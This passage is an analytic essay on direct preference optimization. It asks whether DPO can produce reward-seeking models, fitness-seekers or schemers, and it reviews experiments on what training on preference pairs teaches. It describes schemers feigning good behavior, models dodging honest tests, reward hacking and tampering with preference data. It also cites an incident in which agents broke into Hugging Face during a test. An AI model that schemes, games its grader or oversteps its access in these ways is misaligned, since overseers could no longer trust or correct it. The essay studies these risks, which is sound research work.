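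Another objection is that a label can't separate two processes that produce the same text. If an honest model and a perfect pretender would both write the chosen response, training on it leaves their relative odds unchanged, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Good labels therefore won't remove a pretender that was already there, though this doesn't show that DPO creates one. Karnofsky makes a similarly modest claim for process-based supervision in a reply collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, saying that if developers don't specifically reinforce unintended behavior, there is a chance that they won't get it.

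The argument about graders is weakest where nobody reads the responses. *Four LLM loss functions* associates automatic checkers with a more ruthless kind of misbehavior, in which a model does anything that makes the check more likely to pass. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The post puts DPO in the category of human approval, but the DPO loss works with any source of labels, and NVIDIA has used labels based on whether answers were correct. If a preference file ranked long agent runs by whether a program's tests passed, the labels would again depend on real outcomes.

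### Fitness-seekers and the behavioral selection model

Reward is only one of several things a model could pursue while doing well in training. Redwood Research compares them using the *behavioral selection model*, which treats a trained network as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions predicted to lead to some result. "Motivation" here describes the model's behavior and doesn't imply that anyone could find a separate "motive" inside the network.

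The model places possible motivations on a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests passed to a reward model's score, a simple version is:

response → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

Every motivation that reliably increases something on this chain tends to preserve itself. *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment or at something just before it on the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* aim at something that comes after influence in deployment. For example, a model that wanted power in ten years would try to do well in training because it has to survive training first. *Kludges* are collections of narrower motivations that together produce high-reward behavior, such as one for passing tests and another for writing in a tone the reward model scores highly.

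The position of a model's goal on the graph matters because goals that are close together can have different effects. If a model wants a high number in the reward log and the easiest way to get one is to pass the tests, training reinforces that motive. If the model can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, doing so does not reinforce the motive. The motivation the developer intended can also be at a disadvantage, because when a few tests are wrong, a model that wants correct code will score lower than one that wants the tests to pass.

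Several motivations may do equally well in training, so the graph can't determine which one will appear. Redwood Research gives reasons to take fitness-seekers seriously. A motive that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations than a specialized habit. A schemer needs an additional rule, to seek reward only while that serves its long-term goal, and any part of the rule that training never uses may weaken. But far more long-term goals than fitness-seeking goals would lead to good behavior in training, so simply counting the possibilities favors schemers. Narrow habits are also quick to compute, and what a model learned in pretraining still shapes much of what it does. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

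Fitness-seekers also differ in how much they care about. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens the action at time t according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted by a factor γ:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

One model might want high reward for the whole episode, and another only a high return for its current action. The two behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting. DPO is similar because every token of a response shares one weight in the gradient. Its labels therefore provide little incentive for one part of a response to compete with another.

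According to Redwood Research, a model that seeks influence in deployment is harder to detect than one that seeks reward, because it has a reason to decline the honest test. If developers repeatedly discard models that fail such tests, they may end up with one that has learned to avoid notice. Developers can apply this kind of selection to models trained by any method, including DPO.

### The missing path in offline training

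The behavioral selection model covers any process that strengthens cognitive patterns because of the behavior they cause, not only reinforcement learning. Redwood Research doesn't apply it to offline DPO, so its application here is an inference from the DPO gradient.

Let m stand for the strength of some motive in the network, simplified to a single parameter. In basic policy-gradient training, an update changes m in proportion to

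average, over the model's own responses y, of reward(y) × ∂ log π(y)/∂m

In offline DPO, it changes m in proportion to

average, over the pairs in the file, of weight × [∂ log π(chosen)/∂m − ∂ log π(rejected)/∂m]

In the reinforcement learning formula, training strengthens a motive because the grader liked the response it led the model to write. The graph has a path from the motive through the response and the verdict back to the motive. Offline DPO has no such path, because its preference data doesn't depend on what the model would write. It can strengthen a motive only if the motive makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

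This restriction still allows a motive to please the grader. In the example of the medical answers, we can compare a fixed habit of giving references with a tendency to do whatever the grader likes. We assume that strengthening the habit by one unit raises the log-probability of an answer with references by 0.8 relative to one without. Strengthening the tendency to please by one unit has the same effect, unless the prompt reveals that the grader dislikes references, in which case it lowers the relative log-probability by 0.8.

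| Pair | Push on the habit | Push on the tendency to please |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, chosen answer has references | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Prompt reveals that the grader dislikes references, chosen answer has none | −0.8 | +0.8 |

If all pairs are ordinary, DPO pushes the habit and the tendency to please equally hard, and the outcome depends on what the network already contained and what it learns most easily. The habit probably has the advantage, since the network can learn it without any idea of a grader. If one pair in ten reveals the grader's taste, the average push at the start of training is 0.64 on the habit and 0.8 on the tendency to please. Offline DPO can therefore teach a model to follow what it knows about its grader even if none of the model's own responses is ever judged. However, an ordinary tendency to follow instructions would get the same push if the model read the remark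 about references as a request. To distinguish the two, the file would need pairs in which the grader's taste conflicts with the user's wishes.

A model could also acquire a motive by imitation. An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that language models acquire agent-like behavior by learning to predict text that agents wrote. If a reward-seeking model wrote the chosen responses, and they include passages about what the grader wants, DPO will make such passages more likely. The model being trained would then learn the disposition from its data, without ever having been rewarded for pleasing anyone.

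Offline training also removes one incentive for schemers to behave well. In reinforcement learning, a schemer can protect its goals by behaving well, because good behavior gets rewarded and leaves little for training to correct. Offline DPO doesn't sample responses from the model during training, so behaving well doesn't protect the schemer's goals. Training still runs the model on the responses in the dataset, and the probabilities the model assigns to them affect the update. But to use this, a schemer would have to control those probabilities deliberately, which is a stranger and presumably harder task than writing a pleasing answer.

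Developers still test the finished model, and its own responses matter then. If they train eight versions and ship the one that does best, a motive that helps a version win will reach deployment. A choice among eight carries at most three bits of information, far less than the thousands of labels in a preference dataset provide, so it can select a motive that some version already has but can't create a complicated one. The effect could be larger over many generations of models.

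Iterated training, in which a grader compares the current model's own responses, restores the path through the verdict. Suppose a motive to please shapes a share p of the model's responses, and that these beat the others 70% of the time. Only a pair with one response of each kind can tell them apart, and the chance of drawing such a pair is 2p(1 − p). The motive's wins then exceed its losses by the following share of all pairs:

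| Share of responses the motive shapes | Mixed pairs | Wins minus losses, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 3.8% |

DPO affects a motive most when the motive is common but not universal. A motive that shaped every response equally would be present in both responses of every pair, so comparing them could do little to strengthen or remove it. A rare motive may hardly ever appear in a pair.

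A model doesn't need to intend any of this. *Alignment Tampering* describes how a language model can influence its own preference data, because developers build the data from its outputs and a comparison records which response is better but not why. If a model's biased responses are also its best ones, graders will choose them for their quality and training will amplify the bias. That paper is about RLHF, but both conditions also hold when DPO uses the model's own responses.

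Some recipes, such as the one in *WildReward*, fall between the two cases because the model writes all its responses before DPO training begins. The verdicts on those responses can strengthen motives the model had at the start, but not one that first emerges during training, unless the developers collect another round of responses.

### A definition that doesn't mention the update

Whether a DPO model is a reward-seeker is a separate question from how it might have become one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the model's grader rewards. The grader may even be a monitor that watches the model after deployment. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it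 should give an even number and answers 4.

The definition doesn't mention how training computes its updates, so it applies equally to models trained by DPO and by reinforcement learning. It also makes a question about motives testable. Researchers can change what the model believes about its grader, hold other things as steady as possible, and see whether its behavior changes. They don't have to rely on the model's stated reasons, which Højmark and colleagues consider a poor measure because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

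The definition separates reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A coding model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may be following a narrow habit without thinking about a grader. A reward-seeker may behave very well if it believes that the grader rewards good behavior, so its good results on alignment tests are less reassuring than the same results from another model.

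The definition leaves out why the model cares about approval. Højmark and colleagues say that it doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. It also doesn't distinguish between seeking the grader's verdict, reinforcement and deployment, since a model that seeks any of them would usually adjust to news about its grader. Turner's term is much narrower. It would exclude a model that always preferred finishing the task without reward to getting the reward without finishing, even though that model could still shift its coding style to suit a grader and so count as a reward-seeker under the broader definition.

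A model can also be sensitive to its grader's preferences because it is trying to serve users. If it learns that its grader likes short answers, it may infer that users like them too, and write short answers for their sake. Højmark and colleagues test for this by giving the grader and another authority, such as the user or the developer, opposite preferences, so that the model can't satisfy both. To show that DPO taught the model to side with its grader, researchers would also need to run the test on the checkpoints from immediately before and after the DPO stage.

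## Whether a standard learned from comparisons differs from an absolute goal

A grader who labels pairs for DPO has to call one response better even if both are excellent or both are dangerous, whereas a grader who gives marks out of ten can pass or fail both. A model trained on pair labels might therefore learn to beat some alternative instead of learning to be good. For a single prompt, the same response is nearly always best under both aims. But the two aims would lead a model to bring about different situations, and to act differently when there is a rival to beat.

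### The two comparators

The DPO loss compares the chosen response with the rejected one, and the policy with the reference policy. Rearranging the margin separates the two comparisons:

margin = β × (log [π(chosen) / π(rejected)] − log [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)])

The margin is positive whenever the policy favors the chosen response more than the reference policy did, even if the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives how far the loss must fall before the chosen response becomes the more probable one. If the reference policy's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by c, the loss on that pair must fall to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 2, as in the earlier worked example, this threshold is 0.60, just below the starting value of 0.69.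 With c = 50, which can happen when the chosen response is much longer, the threshold is 0.007.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. At the point of lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly had changed order. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. DPO therefore rewards improvement on the reference policy, which can fall well short of preferring the better response.

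### What the loss leaves open

Subtracting the same number from both log-probabilities in a pair leaves the loss unchanged, because the number cancels in the margin. The policy could therefore make both responses a million times less likely without increasing the loss. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses would have to become more likely, and those responses don't appear in the loss for that pair.

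*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an idealized case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as long as the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero and each chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to text that nobody compared. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't rule it out.

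They also analyze a toy policy that ignores word order. Suppose the chosen response is "the soup was hot" and the rejected one is "the soup was cold". Training raises the probability of "hot" and lowers that of "cold", so the four-word response whose probability rises by the largest factor is "hot hot hot hot".

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an even smaller example. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one label for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimizes the loss, but so does (0, 0, 1), which always produces C, the response no grader has seen. In RLHF, the policy would generate C during training and the reward model would score it, perhaps wrongly. In offline DPO, nothing evaluates C, so its probability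 depends on how the network generalizes.

The loss also does not depend on how good the two answers are overall. Suppose two answers to a question about a drug dose recommend five times and fifty times the safe amount. If the log-probabilities are the same, this pair produces the same loss and the same weight as a pair of excellent answers. In reinforcement learning with marks out of ten, a policy whose usual answers earn a six would become less likely to give either of these. A model trained by DPO can still learn from the pair that a smaller overdose is better, which is one reason pairs written by weak models can help a stronger one. But the labels do not indicate that the chosen answer is unacceptable.

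### The case that the difference is slight

Learning from comparisons doesn't necessarily give the model a different kind of goal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons fix a full ranking of the responses to a prompt, including the distances between them. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an example in which graders prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Comparisons leave only the scale's zero point undetermined, and choosing the highest-ranked response doesn't require one, just as choosing the warmest room doesn't.

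The rival drops out as well. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Azar, Rowland and colleagues consider a policy that maximizes its average lead over a rival's responses y′:

average of [r(y) − r(y′)] = r(y) − average of r(y′)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy's output, so maximizing the lead also maximizes the reward, and vice versa. Zhang and Ranganath prove more broadly that if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, the policy with the highest win rate against one rival policy also has the highest win rate against every other.

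When the model writes one response and the episode ends, reinforcement learning also works through differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero. The policy can make one response more likely only by making others to the same prompt less likely, so scores of nine and eight on an easy prompt have about the same effect on training as scores of two and one on a hard prompt.

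Decision theory usually represents a goal as a consistent ranking of options, including gambles between them, and the zero of the resulting utility scale is arbitrary. On this view, an agent with an absolute goal is one whose comparisons cover everything it might bring about. When people use a DPO model, the prompt normally contains no second response, and the developer may have deleted the reference policy. A model that wanted to beat the alternative would therefore have nothing specific to beat, and its best course would be to write the response that graders would rank highest.

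### Which situations are better to be in

The comparisons in a DPO file leave out one thing that an ordinary goal includes. Each label compares two responses to the same prompt, so the file never records whether it is better to face one prompt or another. Two reward functions can disagree completely about this and still predict the same labels:

| Situation and response | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
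|---|---|---|
| Easy request, good answer | 1 | 11 |
| Easy request, poor answer | 0 | 10 |
| Hard request, good answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hard request, poor answer | 0 | 0 |

Under either function, the best policy answers both requests well. The choice of function matters only for an agent that can influence which requests it gets. Function 1 gives such an agent no reason to prefer easy requests, but under Function 2 a poor answer to an easy request is worth ten times as much as a good answer to a hard one. The agent would therefore benefit from driving away people with hard problems.

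*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general way to think about such gaps. If two reward functions produce the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. This is harmless in uses where every function that fits the data leads to the same result, but it may be serious in others. In the one-response setting, Lamparth and colleagues identify the prompt-only shift with *potential shaping*, a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The gap is a problem for an agent that chooses its next task, but not for a chatbot that answers whatever prompts it receives.

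The best reason to think that comparative training matters for safety is that single-response DPO does not directly train a model to rank situations. Many of the behaviors that worry safety researchers, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, move an agent into a situation where it can achieve more. An absolute goal, such as solving as many problems as possible, ranks situations and so gives the agent a motive for such moves.

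A model that DPO never trained to choose among situations may still prefer some to others. If it ranks responses by how pleased the user will be, it has some representation of pleased users, and it might well use that representation to choose among users. Pretraining may also have left it with preferences about situations that no DPO label would correct. RLHF has the same weakness if its reward model learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

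The gap also shrinks when graders compare whole conversations. Suppose a user vaguely reports a software bug. In one conversation the model asks for the error log and fixes the bug, and in another it guesses wrongly and the user gives up. A label that ranks the first conversation higher also ranks the state in which the user has shared the log above the state in which the user is annoyed, at least as steps toward those endings.

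Without discounting, potential shaping adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. If the final state has a potential of zero, these terms cancel over a whole conversation, apart from a constant for the starting prompt, as the values V do in the token-level reading of DPO. Labels on complete conversations can therefore determine each conversation's total reward, up to that constant, but not how that reward is divided among the steps.

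When an agent works for hours from one instruction, almost everything it might want to bring about happens after that instruction. If runs in which the agent obtained extra server access tended to be preferred, DPO would reinforce the steps that led to that access. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) extends DPO in another way, by contrasting responses to different prompts, where the constants need not cancel.

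### How wide a margin is wide enough

A goal can also differ in whether anything satisfies it. The DPO loss has a natural stopping point if graders disagree. Suppose three out of four prefer response A to response B. The average loss at margin m is

−0.75 log σ(m) − 0.25 log σ(−m)

which is lowest where σ(m) = 0.75, at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.10. A wider margin would overstate the graders' agreement. In general the ideal margin is the logarithm of the odds, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive. This is a larger change than it may sound. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.10 means that the policy has multiplied the reference policy's odds of A over B by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000.

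With one-sided labels, the second term disappears and no finite margin is ideal, although the gradient weight drops from 0.25 at a margin of 1.10 to about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Azar and colleagues point out that a stronger KL penalty doesn't help, because the ideal policy never gives the rejected response, whatever the value of β. Graders can also easily agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three graders will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Most preference datasets either use one grader per pair or publish only the majority's choice. In practice, developers stop training early, and conflicting labels on similar pairs partly substitute for a split vote.

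The underlying reason is that DPO works in log-odds. Raising the probability of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues proposed using the win probability itself, which can't exceed one. Their method, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss = (log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2β))²

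The margin is β times the difference of log-ratios, so IPO's target is a margin of one half. Past that point the loss rises again and training narrows the margin. According to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and can therefore dominate the KL term, while IPO's preferences are bounded. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one of them always wins, DPO pushes the winner's probability toward 100% at any β. IPO stops at 62% with β = 1 and at 99.3% with β = 0.1.

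Another alternative is the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − margin), which is flat once the margin reaches 1. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat all three as ways of training a classifier to predict which response won. For a single pair, minimizing each average loss gives these margins:

| Share of graders who prefer A | DPO (logistic) | IPO (squared) | Hinge |
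|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.50 | Any value of 1 or more |

When the file holds only one label per pair, every pair falls in the last row. IPO then aims for the same margin whether the difference in quality is slight or large. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this pushes harder on hard pairs than on easy ones.

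In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell account for the strength of a preference by subtracting an offset from the margin inside the logistic function. The offset grows with the difference between the two responses' scores. With an offset of 2, the gradient weight is still 0.50 when the margin reaches 2, compared with 0.12 in ordinary DPO. This pushes the margin higher when one response is clearly better, but the loss is still logistic, so no finite margin minimizes it when every label for a pair favors the same response. Fisch and colleagues give each pair a finite target by training the margin to match the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses.

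A loss with a stopping point can still allow over-optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using all three losses and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the results. With every loss, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. The decline was smallest with IPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. Tang and colleagues found that different losses reached similar trade-offs between performance and drift once β suited the loss. IPO limits the gap between two log-ratios, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that it doesn't limit how far each probability drifts from the reference, so both can fall together. This probably helps explain why over-optimization still occurs with IPO. In iterated training that replaces the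 reference policy after each round, the margin also starts again from zero, so the policy can keep moving even though the loss caps the margin in every round.

Even a loss that prevented over-optimization wouldn't necessarily produce a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option above some threshold and stops looking. When the IPO loss reaches its minimum, the training algorithm stops changing the weights. If the model uses those weights to search for the response most likely to please the grader, it will keep doing so after training ends. Similarly, a loss with no finite optimum doesn't necessarily produce a model that pursues a goal without limit. A logistic loss for distinguishing cats from dogs also has no finite optimum when the pictures are cleanly separated. Further training moves the network's predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1, but doesn't give it a goal of finding cats.

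Developers who want a model to stop at "good enough" would do better to reflect that in the preference labels. They could prefer an agent that fixes a bug and stops over one that also rewrites half the codebase. A model trained with any of these losses could learn the difference.

### When beating the rival could be the aim

IPO maximizes the probability of beating a rival policy, minus a KL penalty. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), the rival is the reference policy. When the rival is fixed, this goal differs little in kind from an absolute one, because each response has some average probability of beating the rival, and that probability serves as an ordinary reward between zero and one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the optimal policy as proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(win probability of y / β), which is the RLHF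 solution with the win probability in place of the reward.

DPO's objective resembles a contest less than IPO's does. Zhang and Ranganath argue that some form of win rate is the only measure of a model that reflects both the preferences and how often the model writes each response. They show that lowering the DPO loss can lower the win rate. For example, an update might improve how the model ranks the pairs in the training data while making it write more bad responses that aren't in the data. In their experiments with objectives that do target win rate, no variant was consistently best. How far training had reduced the loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did.

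A comparative aim has an advantage over an absolute one when preferences are *intransitive*. Suppose graders prefer thorough answers to short ones, friendly answers to thorough ones, and short answers to friendly ones, each by 75% to 25%. No assignment of rewards fits this cycle, and if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three styles the same reward. A model that could predict its rival's answer could pick the style that beats it and win 75% of the time, which is better than any fixed ranking allows. Tang and colleagues note that without a total order one may need a different idea of the best policy, such as a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. Here the equilibrium is to use each style a third of the time, which no rival can beat more than half the time.

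Azar and colleagues tested a partly intransitive example with four responses. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the third and fourth. With β = 0.1, IPO settled on the fourth response and DPO on the first, which they attribute to the lopsided 99% result. This is a little puzzling because, if every pair appears equally often, the exact DPO optimum ranks responses by their average win rate, which puts the fourth first. The first response can rank highest if the data contain far more comparisons between it and the second than between any other pair. When no consistent ranking underlies the labels, the top response depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

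In *self-play*, the rival is the model itself, or a copy that trains alongside it. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for learning Nash equilibria from human feedback. A model's average win rate against itself is always 50%, however good the model is, because each win is also a loss. Training can push the model toward better responses only if it holds the rival fixed while updating the other side. The standard then rises as the model improves, so a response that won earlier in training may lose later.

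To weaken its rival, a model would usually have to influence the grader, who sees both responses. If it expected the other answer to recommend surgery, it could include a warning to distrust anyone who does. That warning might win a side-by-side comparison, but a grader who marked each answer alone would have no reason to reward it.

Copies of a model could also do the opposite and hold back together. If every response is equally low-effort, one in each pair is still labeled "chosen", and the labels don't show that all of them could have been better. Absolute scores would at least record the low quality, although the policy gradient couldn't correct it until the model wrote something better.

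### What each view predicts for inner alignment

If the difference between comparative and absolute standards is slight, a DPO model should have roughly the same inner-alignment problems as an RLHF model trained on the same preferences. The comparative form of the labels would neither cause nor prevent those problems. Switching from DPO to IPO would change how strongly the model favors certain responses, but probably not what it aims at. Telling the model it is competing with a weak answer shouldn't make it try less hard.

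If the difference matters, a model trained on single responses should have weaker or less predictable preferences about which situations it ends up in than one trained on absolute scores for long tasks. Those preferences would neither match nor violate the training standard, because the standard doesn't cover them. Both reward functions in the table above fit the labels perfectly, yet one would lead an agent to avoid hard problems. A model that had learned to beat a rival might also adjust its effort to the rival's quality, or attack an answer it expected a grader to see beside its own.

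For a model that answers one prompt at a time, a standard learned from comparisons seems to differ little from an absolute goal. Bradley-Terry comparisons determine everything such a model needs to choose a response, so absolute scores would teach it little more. The case for a difference is stronger for agents, but comparing whole runs removes much of that difference, so developers shouldn't rely on DPO to keep an agent from caring about its situation. They could test for this by training models on the same tasks, some with comparisons and some with absolute scores, and then letting each model choose between easy and hard assignments.

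## What training on pairs teaches a model

More than one standard can fit the same preference data. If every chosen response has three headings and every rejected one has two, the labels fit "write three headings", "write more headings", and "write whatever this grader likes". Training experiments can show which standard the trained model follows. Under ordinary offline DPO, models seem to learn mostly the differences between chosen and rejected responses, and they often take a difference further than any example in the data does.

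### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built almost exactly this file. Their starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained copies of it on responses with a controlled number of headings, using either DPO on pairs or supervised training on single responses, and then counted the headings in answers to new prompts:

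| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised training on responses with three headings lowered the model's heading count toward three. DPO on pairs in which a three-heading response was preferred to a two-heading one raised the count to 81, at which point nearly every word was a heading. The direction of the difference caused this, since reversing the labels almost eliminated headings and pairs with equal counts changed very little. Supervised training can also overshoot. Training on nine-heading examples brought the count to 24.6, which is strange for a method based on imitation.

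The model learned from the three-over-two pairs to favor more headings, with no limit on the number. If it had learned a target, it would have cut its headings, because no chosen response had more than three. Suppose that each extra heading adds w to the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. The margin on every pair is then βw. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires w = 10, so the policy has multiplied the relative odds of one more heading by e^10, or about 22,000. The same factor applies to the eightieth heading as to the third. A real network need not be this regular, but the calculation shows how training on pairs that differ by one heading can produce a page of headings.

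Writing 81 headings looks more like a habit with nothing to limit it, though an outsider might think the model was maximizing something. A model trying to please the grader behind these labels would have little reason to think that someone who liked three headings better than two would enjoy eighty. Since the model was small and the feature trivial, a stronger model might still infer more about its grader from richer data.

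Differences in general quality have a similar but smaller effect. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every response written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, the chosen responses were the 8B model's own answers and the rejected ones were the 3B model's, so no chosen response was better than what the 8B model already wrote. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

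The gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had so far received only supervised fine-tuning. Preference data that its developers had built from the answers of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge, raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without a judge, and reached 63.4. When the 1.5B model wrote the chosen answers and a weaker model wrote the rejected ones, the average still rose to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself scores only 45.8. The developers of Olmo 3 later took their strong-over-weak rule from this work.

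### Why a difference can be better than either answer

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Write α for the cosine of this angle, so that α = 1 is a perfect model. There are two teachers, a better one with α_c and a worse one with α_r, and a student with α_0. Training pushes the student toward the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's. It can improve the student if

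(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) − α_0 × overlap > 0

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors.

If a student is at 0.8 and its teachers are at 0.5 and 0.3, both teachers are worse than the student, but the difference between them has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so training can help unless the overlap exceeds 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. Training must also stop in time, because longer training fits the student to the teachers' errors as well.

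The proof therefore depends on the errors being largely unrelated. This assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, because language models share training data and stylistic tendencies.

### Which difference the model picks up

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on pairs of mathematical solutions learn from the correctness of the final answer. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family on solutions that were all written by a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. They built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 problems: right answers preferred over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Before DPO, the model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. All four sets raised its score, to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the set that favored wrong answers over right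 ones. Right over wrong helped most, and wrong over wrong helped least.

A model that had learned to aim at correct answers, or at having its answers marked correct, should have become worse when the chosen answers were wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal is in the quality of the reasoning. In a separate experiment, they paired chosen solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model with rejected solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, and had a language model rate the solutions on five qualities. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in ratings matched or beat training on all 16,500. The most reliable quality for selecting pairs was whether each step followed from the one before.

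This explanation fits the second experiment better than the first. In the first, one model writes both solutions, so there is no obvious reason for its wrong solutions to be better reasoned than its right ones. Some of the gain in that experiment may come from DPO on mathematical text, regardless of which solution is labeled as preferred.

Often the most regular difference between two writers is style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature, such as putting the final answer in a box, predicts the label when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If the first model uses the feature with probability p_c and the second with probability p_r, a judge that looks only at the feature is right with probability

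1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the larger model boxes 90% of its answers and the smaller one 30%, a judge that picks the boxed answer, and guesses when both or neither are boxed, will pick the larger model's answer 80% of the time without reading the mathematics. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because they still box answers at different rates. A network could also use differences that don't show up in the overall rates. If the larger model used bullet points more often than the smaller one in mathematics and less often in conversation, their overall rates could match, but a network that can recognize the subject could still use both differences.

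Curci and colleagues then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, on different sets of responses to the same prompts. When the responses came from many models and a language model judged them, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When they came from a single pair of models, its score fell by 0.14 points, averaged over the pairs tested. Six other models all improved on average with the many-model data. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, three of the six got worse, and the others stayed level or gained much less than with the many-model data. The many-model data had a judge as well as more models writing responses, but adding more of these models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

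The researchers describe the training as consistent with reward hacking, though there is no grader here for the model to fool. The label means that the larger model wrote the response, so a student that copies the larger model's style has fitted the label correctly. The student counts as inner aligned because it matches the standard it was trained on, but that standard is bad because it uses authorship as a stand-in for quality.

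These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that a single Qwen pair raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's score from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with the full OLMo 2 preference data. The two studies used different models and prompts, and nobody has established which difference matters. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on both strong-over-weak pairs and GPT-judged pairs. They found that the two kinds improved different benchmarks, and that the judged pairs worked well only when the two responses contrasted sharply.

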